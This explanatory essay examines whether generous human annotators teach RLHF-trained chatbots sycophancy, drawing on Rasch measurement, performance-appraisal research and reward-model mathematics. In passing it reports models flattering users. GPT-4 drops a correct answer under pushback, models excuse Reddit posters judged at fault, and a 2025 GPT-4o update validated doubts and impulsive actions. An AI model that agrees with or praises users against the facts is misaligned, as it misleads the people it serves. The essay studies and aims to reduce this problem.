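# Correcting rater leniency in human feedback to reduce learned sycophancy

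## Human feedback, sycophancy and rater error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers adopted it because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. Chatbots trained this way tend to agree with users who are wrong and to praise work that does not deserve it, which AI researchers call sycophancy. A common explanation is that people like agreement and so reward it when they judge answers.

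Two examiners can give the same essay different marks because one is more generous. Specialists in educational testing have built statistical models that estimate each examiner's generosity and remove its effect from the marks. If overly generous annotators (the people who score or compare answers for AI developers) teach chatbots to flatter, those models might help correct the problem. Much depends on whether annotators are generous to every answer or only to answers that agree with the user.

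### How feedback becomes behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three stages of the standard method for training on human feedback, which dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers first take a base model, which can only continue a text, and train it on questions paired with good answers until it responds like an assistant. Next, people judge the assistant's answers, and developers use those judgments to train a reward model. This second language model, usually a copy of the first, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number for how good the answer is. In the last stage, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the text coherent.

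Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

These scores are measured in logits, the unit of log-odds. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one logit raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's actual choices as closely as the formula allows.

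That procedure rewards whatever people tend to prefer, whether correctness or flattery, regardless of why they prefer it. The last stage then trains the assistant against the reward model with no annotator present, so if annotators slightly favored flattering answers in the comparisons, flattery can be rewarded thousands of times. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for the real goal and regards some over-optimization of it as unavoidable. A statistical survey that shares the book's title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the procedure as converting noisy preference data into a latent utility function. The survey also covers direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves, so it relies on the same human judgments.

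Those judgments come in two main forms. A pointwise rating is a score, or a thumbs up or down, for a single response. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. According to Lambert, developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer a response, for example on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training the reward model.

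In some collection schemes, the annotator writes the prompt and then judges the answers, so an answer that flatters the user also flatters the person rating it. Lambert lists whether the same person should do both jobs as an open question because of concerns about sycophancy.

One well-documented failure involved ratings from ordinary users. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because the model had started validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is an informed guess, since OpenAI made several changes at once and published no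 test that separates their effects.

Human feedback is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones. AI models also supply many of the preference judgments, at less than a cent each, while Lambert puts the price of a human judgment at a dollar or more. Lambert's book gives the rule of thumb that human data are noisy but low in bias, while AI data are less noisy but more biased. The rule warrants some caution, because the book's chapter on preference data lists sycophancy among the biases that come from humans.

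### What counts as sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means going along with what users claim, want or believe about themselves when the model should have corrected them, added a caveat or pushed back. Unwarranted praise also counts as sycophancy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of sycophancy in GPT-4. Asked which country produced the most rice in 2020, the model correctly named China. When the user replied, with no evidence, that this did not seem right, the model apologized and changed its answer to India. If the user had instead begun by saying that China was the largest producer and asked for confirmation, a "yes" would have agreed with the user just as fully, but it would have been correct.

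A measure that only counts agreement cannot distinguish those two cases. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built therefore first labels the user's claim as, for instance, valid, invalid, contested, or a personal experience that no outsider can check. It then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags responses that fail to challenge a claim in need of correction, but not those that make the different mistake of attacking a valid claim.

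A model can also appear sycophantic when it merely lacks the relevant knowledge. For example, a model that can't name the country that grows the most rice may accept a user's wrong answer because it has no better one. To exclude such cases, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a user's false claim as sycophantic only if the model gives the correct answer when the prompt is neutral.

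*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes adopting the user's position from judging the position, or the user, too favourably. A chatbot can tell a user that their argument fails and still call them brilliant. It can also flatter a user by contradicting them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that their actions make sense. They call this social sycophancy. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models on average cleared them in 51% of cases. Reddit votes are a rough standard of right and wrong, but the rate is high enough to suggest that social sycophancy is common.

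### How raters go wrong

Educational testing has settled terms for the ways a rater's marks can depart from the quality of the work. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) briefly defines the main ones, and the definitions apply to annotators with little change.

| Error | What the rater does | An annotator scoring chatbot answers from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Gives higher scores than other raters to work of the same quality | Gives a 6 to answers that colleagues score 5 |
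| Severity | Gives lower scores than other raters to work of the same quality | Gives a 4 to those same answers |
| Central tendency | Keeps to the middle of the scale | Gives a 4 to a superb answer and a 4 to a useless one |
| Halo effect | Lets a general good impression raise the scores for separate qualities | Likes an answer's warm tone and marks up its factual accuracy |
| Rater-by-feature interaction | Is more generous to work that has a certain feature | Adds a point whenever an answer uses bullet points |

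Testing specialists call the error in the last row rater bias, or differential rater functioning. The feature can be anything an analyst can identify, but agreement is the one that matters for sycophancy. A rater with an agreement preference tends to score a response higher than another of equal quality because it endorses the user's view or praises the user. The halo effect can contribute to this preference, since an answer that tells people they are right may leave a good impression that raises its accuracy score.

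The standard tools treat leniency and these interactions as separate problems. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) lists leniency and differential leniency as two of five rater effects. The many-facet Rasch model splits each rating into the quality of the work, the difficulty of the criterion, the severity of the rater and the thresholds between points on the scale. Winsteps' help page *Rater misbehavior* explains that its widely used program for this kind of analysis adjusts for leniency automatically once raters are in the model. To find an interaction, the analyst has to specify the feature involved and request the interaction analysis.

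Eckes also distinguishes between comparing a rater with other raters and comparing a rater with an outside standard, such as scores that a group of experts has agreed on. The two comparisons can give opposite results, because raters who all make the same mistake still agree with each other. High agreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

### The hypothesis in four claims

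The idea that generous annotators make chatbots sycophantic, and that testing statistics can put this right, sounds like a single thought. It contains four claims, each of which could fail while the others hold:

1. Annotators differ in leniency.
2. Lenient or agreeable annotators favour flattery.
3. Reward models learn this from them.
4. A statistical correction for leniency would remove it.

Annotators almost certainly differ in leniency. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries for OpenAI. They found three raters consistently lenient and three others mostly severe. Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking of the systems that had written the summaries. They present this as a proof of concept, and many summaries had only one rater.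 They add that AI developers often hire annotators through crowdsourcing sites, with less training than professional essay scorers get, so the differences may well be larger elsewhere. The study did not measure flattery.

The hypothesis is most likely to go wrong in the step from leniency to flattery, because scoring everything high is a different error from scoring agreement high. For example, a user with a mistaken belief might get two answers, one that corrects the user and deserves a 5, and one that agrees and deserves a 4. The numbers below are invented.

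| Annotator | Answer that corrects the user | Answer that agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 4 |
| Lenient: adds 1 to everything | 6 | 5 |
| Agreement preference: adds 2 for agreeing | 5 | 6 |

The lenient annotator still ranks the better answer first, while the annotator who prefers agreement ranks the worse one first. Both average 5.5, one point above the accurate annotator, so they look equally generous if only averages are compared. Subtracting one point from all their scores fully corrects the lenient annotator's ratings, but the other annotator's scores become 4 for the correction and 5 for the flattery, which still ranks the flattery higher.

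The claim also mentions agreeable annotators, which mixes in a third concept. Agreeableness is the Big Five personality trait of tending to be cooperative, trusting and averse to conflict. Cheng and colleagues collected data that can test whether agreeable people especially like sycophantic chatbots. In two experiments, 1,604 participants answered a personality questionnaire and rated either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model's response to a personal conflict. Participants who scored one point higher on agreeableness rated response quality about 0.15 to 0.17 points higher on a seven-point scale. If agreeable people especially liked flattery, this increase should have been larger for the sycophantic model, but no such difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The two differences that were significant before correction, for trust in the model's performance and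 willingness to use it again, ran in the opposite direction. The participants were acting as users, with no scoring guide or payment per label, and the analysis could have missed a small link. Still, the agreeable people in these experiments seem mildly lenient, with no sign of an extra preference for agreement.

Participants as a whole rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher on average. The problem here is a shared agreement preference, the part of the preference for agreement that is common to the whole pool of raters. Removing the most lenient or most agreeable raters would do little to correct it.

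Researchers disagree about whether reward models learn flattery from annotators. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for validation, often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Sycophancy may also have sources other than annotators. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This effect comes from text in the prompt while the model is in use, so more accurate ratings might not reduce it.

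The last claim, that correcting for leniency would remove the flattery, faces all of these difficulties and has further requirements. To estimate rater severity, an analyst needs linkage, which is overlap between what different raters score. Without it, the analyst can't tell a harsh annotator from one who drew a bad batch of answers. Linkage only lets the analyst compare raters with one another. If every annotator adds the same two points for agreement, no annotator stands out, and the flattering answers look better. To expose this shared error, the analyst also needs anchor items, which are responses or pairs whose correct score comes from outside the rater pool.

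## What performance appraisal found about lenient raters

Managers' ratings of their staff help decide pay and promotion, and psychologists have studied the errors in those ratings for about a century. In 1922, the psychologist Kingsbury warned companies about overly generous "high markers" and advised them to compare each assessor's ratings with the company average. Research since then strongly supports the claim that raters differ in leniency, but gives much less support to the claim that lenient raters are the ones who reward flattery. The closest parallel to a sycophantic chatbot in this research is an employee who flatters the boss.

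### How much of a score comes from the rater

An employee's score depends substantially on who gives it. *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency* (McNeal, 2019) reviews several attempts to measure this. In one, Hoyt and Kerns pooled 79 studies of people rating other people and attributed 37% of the variance in scores to the raters. The share rose to nearly half when raters had to draw inferences about the person, as they usually do when they judge performance.

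Part of that share is leniency in the strict sense, meaning that some raters score higher than others across the board. Kane and colleagues attributed over a quarter of the variance in ratings of police sergeants, patrol officers and nurses to this tendency. A later study of doctors produced nearly the same figure.

O'Neill, McLarnon and Carswell studied ratings of managers by several kinds of colleague. They attributed 29% of the variance to the managers and between 50% and 71% to the raters. About half of the raters' share came from how lenient or severe each rater was overall, and the other half came from particular raters scoring particular managers unusually high or low. Subtracting each rater's overall severity removes only the first half, but the second matters just as much for sycophancy. If annotators resemble these colleagues, a perfect correction for leniency would leave about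 half of the rater error in place.

### Who rates leniently

A rater's past scores can help correct their current ones only if their leniency is stable. The psychologist J. P. Guilford proposed in 1954 that leniency is a lasting characteristic of the rater, and later work mostly agrees. In *Rater leniency and performance appraisal discomfort*, Villanova, Bernardin and colleagues (1993) had 178 business students rate their teammates on three group projects and found that leniency was stable. Kane, Bernardin and colleagues (1995) found relatively stable leniency in three real appraisal settings in *Stability of Rater Leniency*. For *Rater Rating-Level Bias and Accuracy in Performance Appraisals*, Kane, Bernardin and colleagues (2015) studied 125 associate store managers at a large retailer who rated their subordinates, peers and bosses. The managers' general level of scoring was again stable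 across situations. Bernardin is an author of all three studies, so they are not fully independent, but they cover students, store managers and real appraisals.

Personality explains some of these differences. Bernardin, Cooke and Villanova (2000), in *Conscientiousness and agreeableness as predictors of rating leniency*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 111 students who were rating their peers. More agreeable students gave higher ratings (r = 0.33), and more conscientious students gave lower ones (r = −0.37). Students high in agreeableness and low in conscientiousness gave higher ratings than the other students as a group. Agreeableness shared about 11% of its variance (0.33 squared) with these students' rating levels.

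That figure now looks somewhat high. In 2015 Harari, Rudolph and Laginess published a meta-analysis of 21 studies, whose results McNeal reports:

| Trait of the rater | Correlation with the ratings given |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.25 |
| Extraversion | 0.12 |
| Emotional stability | 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.10 |

The link between agreeableness and leniency holds, but it explains only about 6% of the variance. The link with conscientiousness changes sign, and conscientiousness explained no additional variance once the analysts accounted for the other traits. But conscientious store managers in the 2015 study did give subordinates lower scores when they were highly accountable for those scores. A developer has no good reason to expect conscientious annotators to be either harsh or generous.

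The 0.25 relates a trait to the scores that people give, whether or not those scores are wrong. Managers influence how well their staff perform, as McNeal points out in another context, so an agreeable manager's high scores may be partly deserved. Some individual studies have also found little or no relationship. *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings* (Cheng, Hui and Cascio, 2017) did find that extroverted and agreeable people rated colleagues more generously, in a sample of 72 employees of a Hong Kong estate agency. But its agreeableness questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.49, so it measured the trait poorly.

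Diaz, in *Personality and rater bias*, suggests that organizations use personality tests to choose who appraises others, but the gain would be small. If a company kept only the less agreeable half of its annotators, average agreeableness would fall by 0.8 standard deviations, assuming the trait follows a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.25 between agreeableness and the scores annotators give, the average score would fall by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The company would lose half its annotators, and the scores would fall for honest and flattering answers alike.

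Other characteristics are even less useful for screening. McNeal found contradictory results for intelligence, and modest or inconsistent ones for gender, race and age. McNeal's own study, in a multinational healthcare company, did not find that high performers judge others more severely.

### What makes the same rater more generous

Giving someone a bad score is unpleasant. Villanova and colleagues used a 20-item questionnaire to measure their students' discomfort in appraisal situations, and the answers predicted who would be lenient. Cheng, Hui and Cascio list older explanations consistent with this finding. A manager may fear that the employee will learn of a low score and resent it, or that a weak team will make the manager look bad. Some managers inflate scores to win promotions for their people and so gain a reputation for influence.

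An experiment by Randall and Sharples, in *The impact of rater agreeableness and rating context on the evaluation of poor performance*, shows how these pressures combine. They gave 230 government employees a half-page report on a manager who had handled a situation badly, and asked them to score the manager's initiative, attention to profit and care for staff, each from 1 to 9. Most of the employees first met a young man introduced as the manager, and expected to give him feedback in person. They also read his self-assessment, which described his work as poor, satisfactory or excellent. Half of them expected to work with him again.

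The participants all received the same report of his work, but their scores varied a great deal. Participants scored him higher if they were agreeable, had read a flattering self-assessment, or expected to work with him again. The three effects were mostly additive and together explained 58% of the variance in the total score. Agreeableness had the largest effect. The participants had already had an hour of training that covered how to rate accurately.

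Randall and Sharples think the raters were avoiding conflict. They found no significant correlation between agreeableness and scores in a control group that did not expect to give feedback in person, and concluded that the two correlate only when raters expect a face-to-face meeting. But the control group had only 20 members, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.44 to reach significance, and the study could have missed an effect of ordinary size.

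The purpose of an appraisal also matters. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, combined 22 experiments, with 57,775 ratings or raters in total, that compared scores for pay or promotion with scores for research or staff development. Scores with consequences for the employee were higher by about a third of a standard deviation. The average conceals large differences between settings:

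| Setting | Extra leniency when the score has consequences, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Real workplaces | 0.41 |
| Laboratories | 0.09 |
| Superiors rating subordinates | 0.40 |
| Subordinates rating superiors | 0.09 |
| Raters who observed the person live | 0.41 |
| Raters who read a written description | 0.15 |
| Raters who watched a video | −0.04 |

Only four studies used written descriptions and two used videos. Among the last three rows, only the contrast between live observation and video was significant. Still, it makes sense that consequences inflate scores most when a real manager rates a real subordinate, and very little when a volunteer rates someone on a screen.

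Making raters answer for their scores can make them more or less lenient, depending on whom they answer to. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarizes research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that people who have to justify a decision shift towards their audience's view if they know it and think harder if they don't. A rater who answers to an employee with a high opinion of their own work knows the audience's view, and in an experiment by Klimoski and Inks such employees received higher scores. A reviewer who checks scores for accuracy and keeps their own opinion private should be a better influence. Jawahar and Williams thought accountability might reduce leniency, citing work that included *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), an experiment with 247 students.

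*Rapid evidence assessment of the research literature on the effect of performance appraisal* (Barends, Janssen and Marenco, 2016) reports that the 2015 meta-analysis found a weaker link between personality and ratings under high accountability than under low accountability. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agreeable people inflated scores only to avoid conflict, because personality should then matter most when raters have to defend their scores. Perhaps strong pressure raises nearly everyone's scores and leaves less room for temperament to affect them. If so, agreeable people, including annotators, may be mildly generous even when nobody will confront them, as agreeable chatbot users were in experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues.

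### Why lower scores can be no more accurate

The obvious remedy is to tell raters about leniency and ask them to avoid it, which psychologists call rater error training. The trainer describes the common errors, often with examples of suspicious score patterns, such as too many high marks or nearly identical marks for every quality being rated.

Frame-of-reference training teaches all raters the same standard. The trainer explains what each quality means and what behaviour deserves each score. Raters then practise on examples that experts have scored, and discuss why their scores differ from the experts'.

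Woehr and Huffcutt compared the two in a 1994 meta-analysis of 29 studies. As Barends and colleagues summarize it, error training was moderately effective against the halo effect and somewhat less effective against leniency. Frame-of-reference training and training in how to observe behaviour each had a large effect on accuracy. Barends and colleagues follow the usual convention, in which a large effect is about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Combining several types of training gave mixed results.

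Reducing leniency doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate. Bernardin and Pence warned in 1980 that error training can teach raters a new scoring habit and make them less accurate. Murphy and Balzer concluded in 1989 that the usual indicators of rater error are a poor guide to accuracy. A research report from the testing organization ACT describes studies in which some training programmes helped, some did nothing and some did harm.

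In an invented example of how this can happen, four employees deserve scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3, and one rater scores them before and after training.

| | Employee A | Employee B | Employee C | Employee D | Average score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Lenient rater, untrained | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | 1 |
| After error training | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
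| After frame-of-reference training | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

After error training, the average score is exactly right, so the leniency is gone, but each score is still one point off. Worse, the rater now ranks B above A and D above C, whereas the untrained rater had everyone in the right order. Someone who checked only the averages would call the training a success. After frame-of-reference training, the rater is still slightly lenient but far more accurate.

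A high score can be accurate. Researchers have often measured leniency as the distance between a rater's average score and the midpoint of the scale. McNeal objects that this assumes every group of employees is average, when a company that works hard at recruitment would hope for better. A rater who has learned to bring their average down will give good teams unfairly low scores. Correcting for the halo effect has the same problem, because some employees really are good at several things, and forcing their scores apart adds error.

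To measure a rating's accuracy, researchers need an estimate of the score the employee deserved. Researchers often average the scores of several experts who observe the employee under ideal conditions. The result is still an opinion, and critics complain that the method suits only short, observable tasks in a laboratory. But it gives raters a target other than giving lower scores overall.

Training also has practical limits. Diaz notes a concern that its benefits may not last, because people go back to work without applying what they learned. Raters who have learned the standard may also depart from it on purpose, since several of the motives for leniency are conscious. A manager who knows exactly how bad an employee's work is may still rate it generously to avoid trouble. Annotators can train against a fixed standard in much the same way, as long as the standard does not itself reward agreement.

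### When the person being rated flatters the rater

In the experiment by Randall and Sharples, participants gave a poor manager better scores when he thought well of himself, rather like a sycophantic chatbot that praises a weak essay because its author is proud of it. In this respect, leniency at work is a kind of sycophancy by the rater toward the person rated. A chatbot that flatters its rater to get a high score does the reverse. In the workplace this is called ingratiation, which means trying to be liked by someone, for instance by praising them, agreeing with them or doing them favours.

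Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, combined 18 articles on how people try to influence the impression they make. They separated self-promotion, or trying to look competent, from tactics that focus on the other person, which include ingratiation, opinion conformity (agreeing with the rater's views) and other-enhancement (praising the rater). Opinion conformity and other-enhancement correspond closely to the two halves of sycophancy, endorsing the user's view and praising the user.

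| Tactic | Correlation with job performance ratings | Correlation with interview ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on the other person | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Self-promotion | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.24 |

An employee's use of these tactics thus correlates with their performance rating about as strongly as the rater's agreeableness does. An earlier meta-analysis by Higgins and colleagues, which Peck and Levashina quote, found that ingratiation in particular had a correlation with success of 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies. The measures of success included performance ratings and other signs, such as pay.

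These figures don't cleanly measure a preference for agreement. Peck and Levashina's category also includes bargaining, favours and appeals to higher authority, and the 0.25 is based on four correlations. Peck and Levashina acknowledge that their correction for measurement error slightly inflates the results. More importantly, employees who are pleasant to their boss may also be better at their jobs, and correlations from real workplaces can't separate the two.

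There is some evidence that flattery is one cause of lenient ratings. Barends and colleagues describe a longitudinal study in which ingratiation made managers like an employee more, and higher ratings followed. Self-promotion made managers like the employee less and tended to lower the rating. They also report a meta-analysis of 40 studies, which confirmed that raters give better scores to people they like. The purpose of the appraisal did not affect this relationship.

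Leniency depends heavily on what is at stake, and nearly disappears when students rate strangers in a laboratory. If liking someone raises the ratings a rater gives them regardless of the stakes, flattery could still raise ratings where raters have no reason to be lenient. The studies compared ratings made for different workplace purposes, so they stop well short of showing that flattery works on paid annotators. But they give a reason to worry about even those annotators who are not lenient.

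Ingratiation also matches the statistical problem better than leniency does, since a manager can rate a flatterer above a better colleague. Flattery can sway a severe manager as easily as a generous one.

If an employee charms every rater, a statistical analysis like that of O'Neill and colleagues would count the higher ratings as part of the employee's performance. The 29% of variance that they attributed to the managers being rated may therefore include some effect of charm. Similarly, if annotators share a preference for agreement, this kind of analysis would count the effect of that preference as part of a response's quality.

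### How far the comparison extends to annotators

Most of the workplace motives for leniency depend on a relationship. A manager knows the employee, has to deliver the bad news and will keep working with them. A contract annotator typically works anonymously and has no relationship with the system that wrote the text, and the rating doesn't affect the recipient's salary. The closest conditions in Jawahar and Williams's data are laboratory settings, written descriptions and videos, where the effect of consequences was between −0.04 and 0.15. It would therefore be a mistake to predict widespread inflation among annotators from what managers do.

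Annotators still differ in leniency, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found among those who rated summaries for OpenAI. Those differences probably come more from temperament and different readings of the scale than from fear of conflict. Frame-of-reference training is well suited to correcting different readings, since it deals with what the scores mean. Randall and Sharples recommend training managers to handle awkward conversations, but that would not help annotators.

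Annotators do have an audience, the company that pays them. If they believe its reviewers like warm and affirming answers, Tetlock's research suggests that they will favor those answers too. Colleagues can have a similar effect. McNeal describes managers who inflate their scores because they assume that others do, and annotators have the same incentive if their employer grades them on how often they agree with one another. Both pressures shift ratings in the same direction across the whole pool of annotators.

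Ordinary chatbot users, by contrast, choose the question and receive an answer addressed to them. They may also have a stake in that answer, for example when they ask whether they were right to quarrel with a friend. People can be lenient even toward strangers. Cheng, Hui and Cascio mention Uber passengers who gave drivers higher scores because a driver whose average fell below 4.6 stars risked removal from the service. A chatbot has no livelihood to lose, so that kind of pity should matter less. Flattery is the greater concern because it is meant to please the user who is giving the rating.

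Peck and Levashina found that job candidates' attempts to make a good impression were more strongly related to their interview scores when the interviewer did the scoring than when a separate observer did. They had thought the opposite equally plausible, because an active listener might see through such attempts. The result covers self-promotion as well as flattery, and it comes from interviews between people, so it is suggestive at best.

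For human feedback, this implies that the same annotator could be easier to flatter on some tasks than on others. An annotator who judges a stranger's conversation is like the observer, while one who writes a prompt and then judges the replies is like the interviewer, as is a user who clicks a thumbs up. The distinction is less clear when an annotator shares the opinion in a stranger's prompt, because an answer that agrees with the stranger also agrees with the annotator. This must happen often on political or moral questions. To find out whether these differences matter, developers can record with each judgment who wrote the prompt and whether the annotator shares its view.

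## Check which feedback formats let leniency reach the reward

Whether lenient annotators distort a reward model depends on how the developer collects feedback. When one person compares two answers, general leniency applies equally to both, so it doesn't change which one wins. But when different people score different answers, leniency can give a bad answer a higher score than a good one. A preference for agreement, however, affects both kinds of data.

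### How a comparison removes leniency

Suppose that rater $j$ gives response $i$ the score

$$s_{ij} = q_i + c_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of the response, and $c_j$ is a constant that the rater adds to everything, positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one. Real scores also contain random error, which averages out over many ratings. If the same rater judges responses A and B, the difference between the two scores is

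$$s_{Aj} - s_{Bj} = (q_A + c_j) - (q_B + c_j) = q_A - q_B$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so a constant that an annotator adds to every score cancels out. Generous and harsh annotators who agree about quality therefore produce the same training data, and correcting it for leniency would achieve nothing.

A preference for agreement does not cancel when two responses are compared. If the rater adds a bonus $b$ to responses that agree with the user, and only B agrees, the difference between A's and B's scores becomes $q_A - q_B - b$.

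Leniency also cancels when one person gives a thumbs up or down to each of two responses. In the simplest Rasch model, the log-odds of a thumbs up are $q_i + c_j$. Suppose the rater likes exactly one of the two. The chance that it is A is then

$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{exactly one thumbs up}) = \frac{e^{q_A + c_j}}{e^{q_A + c_j} + e^{q_B + c_j}} = \frac{e^{q_A}}{e^{q_A} + e^{q_B}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, which is why education researchers call it a conditional Rasch model, as *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) notes. Leniency still reduces the amount of usable data, because a very lenient rater gives most pairs two thumbs up, and those pairs contain no information about which response is better.

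Exam boards have used comparisons since around 2000, at first to check whether exams from different years were equally demanding. *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system* (Pollitt and Elliott, 2003) describes how examiners had previously judged each script (a candidate's written answers) against a standard in their heads. The same teams then began comparing one script directly with another and deciding which showed evidence of higher value, and a Rasch analysis placed all the scripts on one scale. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, a paper for the exam board AQA, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) observe that absolute marks from a group of judges reveal each judge's leniency or severity. Pure comparisons record neither, because each judge decides only which script is better.

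It is less clear how much of the method's benefit comes from comparing, because comparative judgment also pools many decisions statistically, whereas a traditional mark usually comes from one examiner and goes to the candidate unchanged. In the title of their paper, *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher raise the possibility that the benefit comes from this pooling. If so, AI developers could get some of the same benefit by collecting several independent ratings of each answer.

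Comparisons also can't correct marks that are still used alongside them. *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* considers a method that links the marks on two exams by comparing scripts. If a harsh examiner had taken ten marks off every script sampled from one exam, the link would be wrong. Similarly, a developer who trains on comparisons and then adds pointwise scores from other people could let leniency back into the reward.

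### When leniency survives in ratings

A reward model trained on pointwise ratings usually has no information about who gave each score, so the best it can do is predict the average score for responses of that kind. For honest responses (H) and flattering ones (F), the difference between the averages is

$$\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_F = (q_H - q_F) + (\bar{c}_H - \bar{c}_F)$$

where $\bar{c}_H$ is the average constant of the raters who scored the honest responses, and $\bar{c}_F$ is the same for the flattering ones. If the developer assigns responses to raters at random, the last bracket is close to zero, and leniency only adds noise. If lenient raters happen to score more of the flattery, the bracket is negative and honesty looks worse than it is.

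Suppose an honest answer is worth 4 and a flattering one is worth 3. A lenient rater adds 1 to every score, and a severe rater subtracts 1.

| Who judges what | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Flattering answer if both raters also add 1.5 for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rater scores only the honest answer, lenient rater only the flattering one | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Lenient rater judges both | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |
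| Severe rater judges both | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

In the first row, the flattering answer wins 4 to 3, even though neither rater prefers flattery. When each rater judges both answers, the honest answer correctly wins by one point. In the last column, the raters also share a preference for agreement, and the flattering answer wins in every row.

The opposite assignment would hide that preference. If the lenient rater scored only the honest answer and the severe rater only the flattering one, the honest answer would win 5 to 3.5. The two errors would happen to offset each other, and correcting for leniency would then put the flattering answer ahead.

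A partial split between raters can still do harm. With these numbers and no preference for agreement, the order reverses once the lenient rater scores more than three quarters of the flattering answers and the severe rater scores more than three quarters of the honest ones.

A company could create such a split among paid annotators by giving emotional conversations to one team and technical questions to another. The split is more likely among chatbot users, because they choose their own topics and decide when to rate an answer. Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel may give a thumbs up more readily and also be more likely to receive a validating answer.

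*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, describes several such patterns but doesn't give their size. The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down varied with the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image generation. A model trained to predict thumbs could therefore do well by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the response. Users also tended to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. They often skipped an early clarifying question but rewarded the concrete answer that followed, so the model came to favour long answers over questions. In these cases, generosity depends on the situation as much as on the person, but it distorts the averages in the same way.

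Developers can check for an uneven split before training by labeling each response as validating or not, then testing whether lenient raters scored more of the validating ones. A rater's overall average is a poor measure of leniency here, because a preference for agreement would raise it too. The rater's scores on questions where the user expressed no opinion are a safer measure, and a statistical estimate of severity is better still. The check doesn't work for users who have clicked only once or twice, but developers can still compare their rate of thumbs up across types of conversation.

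### Generosity that depends only on the prompt

Suppose everyone who rates answers to a particular prompt is generous, perhaps because the topic is pleasant. Every response to that prompt then receives the same bonus. In theory this does no harm, because the last stage of training favours some responses over others within each prompt.

The reason lies in the formula for the ideal result of that stage, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write as

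$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is the chance that the trained model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. To get it, we multiply the starting model's chance of giving that response by a factor that grows with the reward $r$, then divide by $Z(x)$, the sum of this product over all possible responses, so that the chances add up to 1. The number $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

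Now add a bonus $h(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta (r(x,y) + h(x))}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta (r(x,y') + h(x))}} = \frac{e^{\beta h(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{e^{\beta h(x)}\, Z(x)} = \pi^*(y \mid x)$$

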